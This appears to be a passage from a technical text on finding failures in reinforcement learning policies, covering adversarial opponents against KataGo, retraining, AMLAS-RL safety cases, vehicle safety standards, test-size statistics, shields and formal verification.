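The faulty `square` function fails on countless inputs but has only one bug, because one edit fixes every failure. Likewise, a policy may fail from thousands of starting states because of a single weakness.

He and colleagues tried two ways of grouping their reports. The first divides the space of possible starts into a grid and counts the cells that contain at least one issue. The second groups runs in which the policy behaved similarly. It needs a threshold for how different two groups must be to count as separate, which they set as a fraction of the largest difference between groups.

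| Task | Issues | Grid cells | Groups, threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 105.6 | 81.0 | 100.2 | 25.4 | 3.8 |
| MountainCar | 3,752.0 | 58.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Acrobot | 5,450.0 | 467.4 | 279.0 | 130.6 | 54.8 |
| Hopper | 1,738.8 | 1,648.8 | 1,029.8 | 93.8 | 56.6 |
| Walker2D | 1,543.2 | 1,508.2 | 1,505.6 | 1,111.2 | 445.2 |

The number of bugs in the CartPole policy could therefore be about 100 or about 4. Counting by grid cell is just as subjective, because the count depends on how finely the grid is divided. He and colleagues split each dimension into five intervals, except in MountainCar, where they used 100. A MountainCar start varies only in the car's position, so with five intervals the count could be at most 5. In Hopper and Walker2D, simulated robots whose starts have many dimensions, the grid has so many cells that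 nearly every issue falls in a separate one.

The number of bugs Eniser and colleagues found also depended on whether they first filtered out similar test states. In LunarLander, they found 59.1 bugs with the filter and 336.2 without it.

These counts are useful for comparing two search methods on the same policy if the grouping rule stays the same. They are poor evidence that one policy is worse than another, especially across tasks. Even runs that look alike may fail for different reasons. A practical way to test whether two failures share a cause is to check whether one repair fixes both, but this is hard to establish because retraining changes so much of the policy at once.

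### An opponent that searches for mistakes

In a two-player game, the opponent's moves help determine which situations a policy faces. Gross and colleagues tested the second player in Connect Four by varying the first player's opening move. The board has only seven columns, so they could try every opening. The second player won after four of them and lost after the other three.

Connect Four also has a perfect oracle, because the result of every opening is known. The second player could have forced at least a draw after each of the three openings that led to a loss.

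Go has far too many possible games to search this way, and every normal game starts from an empty board, so there is no starting position to vary. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. This training serves as the search, because it steers the opponent towards positions that KataGo handles badly.

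The opponents won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by getting it to make serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. Human experts could learn the method and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

A failure rate depends on how the tests are chosen, and here a policy trained to find failures chose them. The result therefore doesn't mean that KataGo loses most of its games. Against players who don't know the trick, KataGo may almost never reach the positions in which it blunders.

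If KataGo played both colours equally often, some of its losses were avoidable. Under scoring rules that exclude draws, one colour can always win from the empty board with perfect play. A perfect player would therefore win at least half of these games, while KataGo won less than 3%.

The reasoning here also resembles the metamorphic oracle, since a program that beats the best human players should beat an opponent that doesn't play well. The argument is looser than in Highway, because a generally weak player can still be good at one trick. But it explains why the result was surprising and why ordinary measures of playing strength would not have revealed the problem.

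The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training. Comparing KataGo's moves with those of another strong program might therefore have missed the weakness, just as comparing versions of PPO could not reveal a bias they all shared.

### Retraining is not a patch

After finding failures, developers can train the policy further on them. Pang and colleagues did this with the aircraft system. They hand-labelled 13,600 moments from crash runs with the best action, added as many from random runs, and trained the networks on both. A new 12-hour search then found 29 crashes, down from 139. The average return on 3,000 ordinary starts barely changed, from 30.73 to 30.74.

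He and colleagues trained their policies further on the runs in which the challenger had done better. They then tested the new policies from the starts that had led to failures before, and also ran a fresh search for failures:

| Task | Failures before | Same starts, after | Fresh search, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CartPole | 77.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MountainCar | 167.2 | 0.0 | 37.4 |
| Acrobot | 1,183.6 | 118.2 | 265.0 |
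| Hopper | 154.4 | 40.0 | 106.2 |
| Walker2D | 251.8 | 5.6 | 105.0 |

Retraining helped in every task, but counting only the known failures overstates the improvement. In Walker2D, known failures fell by 98%, while failures found by a new search fell by 58%. In Hopper, the reductions were 74% and 31%.

The new failures may have existed before retraining, or retraining may have caused them. He and colleagues could find out by running the original policy from the starting states that led to them. If the original policy succeeds from one of those states, retraining caused that failure.

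Correcting `square` fixes it for every input, but nobody can tell from a policy's weights how widely retraining has fixed a failure. The fix may be general, or it may only cover starting states close to those in the new training data.

KataGo is an example of the second possibility. Wang and colleagues also attacked versions of KataGo trained against their method, and the core weakness remained. Tseng and colleagues tested further defences in 2024, and new opponents beat those too.

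Replaying old failures is still a useful regression test, but a pass shows only that those failures are gone. The developer should keep some of them out of the retraining data, so that the test doesn't just measure how well the policy learned its training examples.

The test also needs to include starts from which the old policy succeeded, and to record the result for each start separately. Suppose the old policy succeeds from 990 of 1,000 starts and the new one from 992. Retraining may have repaired two failures and changed nothing else, or repaired ten and caused eight new ones. Both cases give the same total, and they could also give the same average return.

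Finally, the developer has to search for failures again in the new policy, because the earlier search targeted the old one. For a Go program, that means training a new opponent after every repair as well as replaying games against the old opponents.

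## A safety argument for a vehicle steered by a learned policy

A developer who has searched a policy for failures and retrained it still needs good reason to believe the policy is safe to use. Engineers set out their reasons in a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), describes a six-stage method for building a safety case. The method suits components trained on a fixed dataset, such as image classifiers. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, by Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues at the University of York (2025), adapts the method to reinforcement learning under the name AMLAS-RL.

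The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or spending long in any of eight unsafe zones. The policy receives 48 sensor readings and sets the speeds of two wheels. The vehicle starts with 250 units of energy and uses one per step, whatever it does.

### Six stages of evidence

| Stage | Evidence | Change for reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
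| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, based on its task and surroundings | None |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in a form engineers can build to | They overlap heavily with those of the whole system |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, with reasons | Plans for training, internal tests and verification replace datasets |
| 4. Learning | The trained model, a development log and internal test results | The log includes the reward function |
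| 5. Verification | Results from an independent team | Tests follow the verification plan and look for exploited rewards |
| 6. Deployment | Tests in the complete system and a log of errors | The log covers sequences of states |

Engineers can specify how many pedestrians an object detector may miss, but a policy's individual decisions are hard to judge. A left turn may be safe or dangerous depending on what the vehicle does next, so the requirements for a policy have to describe whole trips.

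The third stage changes most because a policy produces its own training data, so there is no dataset to inspect beforehand. Imrie and colleagues apply the old criteria for data to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator has to reproduce the real physics, cover the conditions of use and supply the same kind of sensor readings as the real vehicle. The training plan has to make the agent explore enough. In the example, they assume the simulator is a perfect copy of the vehicle's world, which removes the problem of environment mismatch.

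The developers don't see the verification plan while they build the policy, so they can't tune it to those tests. If a policy fails, they return to an earlier stage.

### What the tests support

Imrie and colleagues set three requirements for the vehicle, all far too lenient for a real one. It must have at least a 0.6 probability of reaching its goal before running out of energy, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and have at most a 0.1 probability of colliding.

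| | Required | Internal test, 1,000 runs | Verification, 500 runs | Starts near the obstacle, 250 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Collided | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

They conclude that the vehicle generally meets its requirements but fails the first two when it starts near the obstacle, so the team should go back to the third stage. The sixth stage therefore remains hypothetical.

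The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A policy with a true success rate of 59%, which fails the first requirement, would score 60.2% or better in about 23% of such internal tests. The drop to 57.6% near the obstacle could also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for 250 runs is about 51% to 64%.

The average time in unsafe zones doesn't test the second requirement at all. If half the trips spent no time there and the other half spent 32 steps, the average would be 16, although half the trips broke the limit. Only the limit on collisions has solid support, because 27 collisions in 500 runs imply a true rate between about 4% and 8%. (The 7.56% in the internal test can't be exact, since it would mean 75.6 collisions.)

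A reviewer should also read the development log carefully. The reward formula printed in the paper subtracts a penalty of −10 for a collision, which adds 10 points to the reward. The trained vehicle rarely collided, so the program probably had the right sign. But the same kind of mistake made GPT-2 write obscene text, so the reviewer should check the code as well as the formula.

### Malfunction and insufficiency

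Standards for road vehicles distinguish between a system that is broken and one that works as built but not well enough. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems but excludes their nominal performance, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken (ISO, 2018). ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functional insufficiencies, in which either the specification or the performance falls short. It excludes faults covered by ISO 26262.

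Applied to the kinds of fault in reinforcement learning, the distinction looks roughly like this:

| Fault | Standard | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A bit flips in the memory that holds the weights | ISO 26262 | The hardware has malfunctioned |
| The on-board program swaps the commands for the two wheels | ISO 26262 | The software does not do what its design says |
| The reward favours circling over arriving | ISO 21448 | The specification is inadequate |
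| The simulated tyres never slipped, so the car corners too fast | ISO 21448 | The policy performs badly in real conditions |
| The policy learned to go right instead of to the goal | ISO 21448 | The policy performs badly in unfamiliar situations |
| The training code lost a minus sign | Debatable | A programmer made an ordinary mistake, but the car runs the resulting weights correctly |

Most failures peculiar to learned policies fall under ISO 21448. The last row shows why the distinction is awkward to apply to them. The mistake is an ordinary bug, but it is in a program that never runs in the car.

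### ISO/PAS 8800 and European aviation

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), addresses the risk from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in a vehicle's AI. It focuses on machine learning but doesn't detail particular methods, so a team with a reinforcement learning policy still needs something like AMLAS-RL to decide what evidence to collect.

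ISO/PAS 8800 is a Publicly Available Specification, which is less settled than a full international standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. ISO is now preparing a series of standards titled *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1, which ISO registered as a new project on 7 October 2026, will define the terms. Part 2 will set general requirements, and later parts can add requirements for specific methods such as machine learning.

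The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) doesn't yet have final guidance on reinforcement learning either. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

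EASA's draft technical guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, covers reinforcement learning. The draft, published in June 2026, also covers "advanced automation", in which a system may operate with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August and still has to consolidate the guidance.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. It asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared operational domain (the conditions in which its makers say it may operate). It also asks for monitoring and control of changes afterwards.

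### Thirty thousand episodes without a failure

Suppose a team wants to claim that its vehicle fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent episodes without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a policy at the limit should pass the test no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

This is roughly 3 / *p*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. At five minutes per episode, one real vehicle would need 2,500 hours, or about 104 days without a break.

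If the team wants to tolerate some failures, it needs more episodes:

| Failures allowed | Episodes needed |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |

The team has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it switches to the next row after each failure, a bad policy gets several chances to pass.

A good policy can easily fail the strictest test, which allows no failures in 30,000 episodes. A policy that fails on average once in 20,000 episodes fails half as often as the requirement allows, but it has only a 22% chance of passing. Even a policy that fails once in 100,000 episodes has only a 74% chance.

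The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent. Suppose the test uses each of 300 obstacle layouts 100 times, and the outcome depends only on the layout. The team then has 300 independent results, which support a limit of about 1 failure in 100.

The test episodes must also come from the conditions in which the vehicle will be used. If 1% of real trips start in thick fog and the policy fails on half of those, the real failure rate is at least 1 in 200, fifty times the limit. A test with no fog would miss these failures. Likewise, 30,000 runs in a simulator support a claim only about the simulator. Runs from a search for failing states also don't count towards the total.

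### Why retraining voids the count

Suppose the vehicle fails in episode 20,001. The team trains the policy on that failure and then runs 10,000 more episodes without another. The team now has 30,000 successful episodes, but 20,000 of them came from the old policy. The new policy may fail where the old one succeeded, so only the 10,000 new episodes count, and they support an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate.

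Starting again from zero after every repair is not quite enough. If a team tests 20 retrained policies, all exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The team should therefore make the test stricter with each attempt, for example by starting with a 2.5% permitted chance of a false pass and halving it each time, so that the total stays below 5%. The first attempt then needs about 36,900 episodes without a failure, and the second about 43,800.

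A policy's behavior can also change without retraining, as a language model's does when it runs on a different inference engine, so the safety claim should specify the software and hardware as well as the weights.

### A shield on a small grid

Imrie and colleagues suggest that if the vehicle fails in deployment tests, the team could add a shield. A shield is a separate, checked program that replaces an unsafe action with a safe one before it reaches the wheels. Take this grid, on which a vehicle can move up, down, left or right:

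| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **A** | | | | Goal |
| **B** | Start | Slope | Slope | Obstacle |
| **C** | | | | |

On a slope, the vehicle rolls one square to the right whatever the policy chooses. A move off the grid leaves it where it is. A program can work out the safe squares in advance:

1. Mark the obstacle, B4, as unsafe.
2. Mark every square from which all actions lead to an unsafe square. This adds B3.
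3. Repeat until nothing changes. The next pass adds B2, because every action there leads to B3, and the pass after that adds nothing.

The other nine squares are safe. While the vehicle is driving, the shield allows only actions that lead to one of them. If the policy chooses "right" at the start, the shield blocks it and uses the policy's next choice, perhaps "up". A simpler check that looked only for a collision on the next move would have allowed "right", since B2 is empty, and the crash would then have been unavoidable.

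If the vehicle starts on a safe square and the model of the grid is correct, the shielded vehicle cannot hit the obstacle. Every safe square has at least one action that leads to another safe square, and the shield allows only those actions. The proof doesn't depend on the policy's weights, so it remains valid after retraining, unlike the evidence from the 30,000 episodes.

Safety by this standard doesn't guarantee that the vehicle arrives. A policy that keeps going up and down between A1 and B1 is safe. The delivery vehicle has a similar problem, because a safe default for one requirement can break another. Stopping may prevent a collision, but a vehicle that stops in an unsafe zone adds to its time there and keeps using energy.

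The guarantee also depends on the model and the sensors. If the floor at A2 is wet and the vehicle sometimes slides down to B2, it can crash even though the shield works as designed. It can also crash if it is at A2 but its sensors place it at A1. The shield would allow "down" because that move leads from A1 to B1, but the vehicle would move onto the slope. Designers can account for such errors by treating every square the vehicle might reach as a possible result, but the shield then blocks more actions and may leave no route to the goal.

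A shield also moves much of the safety argument from a neural network to an ordinary program, which engineers can read and test. Imrie and colleagues mention SARL, a system for autonomous vehicles that uses a shield to enforce formal safety rules during training and use.

### Proofs about the policy itself

Formal verification tries to prove that a system has some property for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tested. For a neural network, one method calculates the range of each unit in turn. Suppose a tiny network sets the vehicle's speed from its distance *d* to the obstacle:

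*h*₁ = max(0, 10*d* − 1)

*h*₂ = max(0, 3 − 10*d*)

speed = 0.25*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂

The team wants to prove that the speed never exceeds 0.7 when *d* is between 0.2 and 0.3. In that range, *h*₁ is at most 2 and *h*₂ at most 1, so the speed is at most 0.75. This limit is too high to prove the property, but it doesn't show a fault, because *h*₁ and *h*₂ can't both be at their maximum at the same time, and the speed is in fact always 0.5. If the program splits the range at 0.25 and repeats the calculation, the limit is 0.625 in both halves, which completes the proof.

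The delivery vehicle has 48 sensor readings, and splitting the range of each in two would give about 280 trillion combinations. Better methods track how the units depend on one another and split only where necessary, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. The proof also covers only one decision. To prove that the vehicle never collides during a trip, the team would need to model how it moves and follow every possible position through up to 250 steps.

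In 2025, Imrie and colleagues still expected formal methods to usually need a simplified model of the system. They built one for the vehicle, in which each state recorded its remaining energy, its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones, and whether it had arrived or crashed. They estimated the probability of each move between states from 5,000 runs, then used PRISM, a program for checking such models, to calculate a 60.4% chance of reaching the goal and a 5.8% chance of a collision.

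These figures add little to the 5,000 runs. Energy falls by one at each step, so it also indicates the time step, and the model moves the same proportion of runs from one state to the next as the simulator did. If the model keeps every energy level separate, PRISM's 60.4% must equal the share of the 5,000 runs that reached the goal. That share has a 95% interval from about 59% to 62%, so even this result doesn't establish the required 60%. If the true rate were 60.4%, the team would need about 40,000 runs for a 50% chance of showing that it was above 60%.

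A proof also depends on someone writing down the right property. The paper uses the code 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but its PRISM formulas swap them. As printed, the formulas require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of trips and to arrive on at most 10%. The reported results don't have the two swapped, so this is probably a misprint, but PRISM would check the wrong formulas without raising an error.
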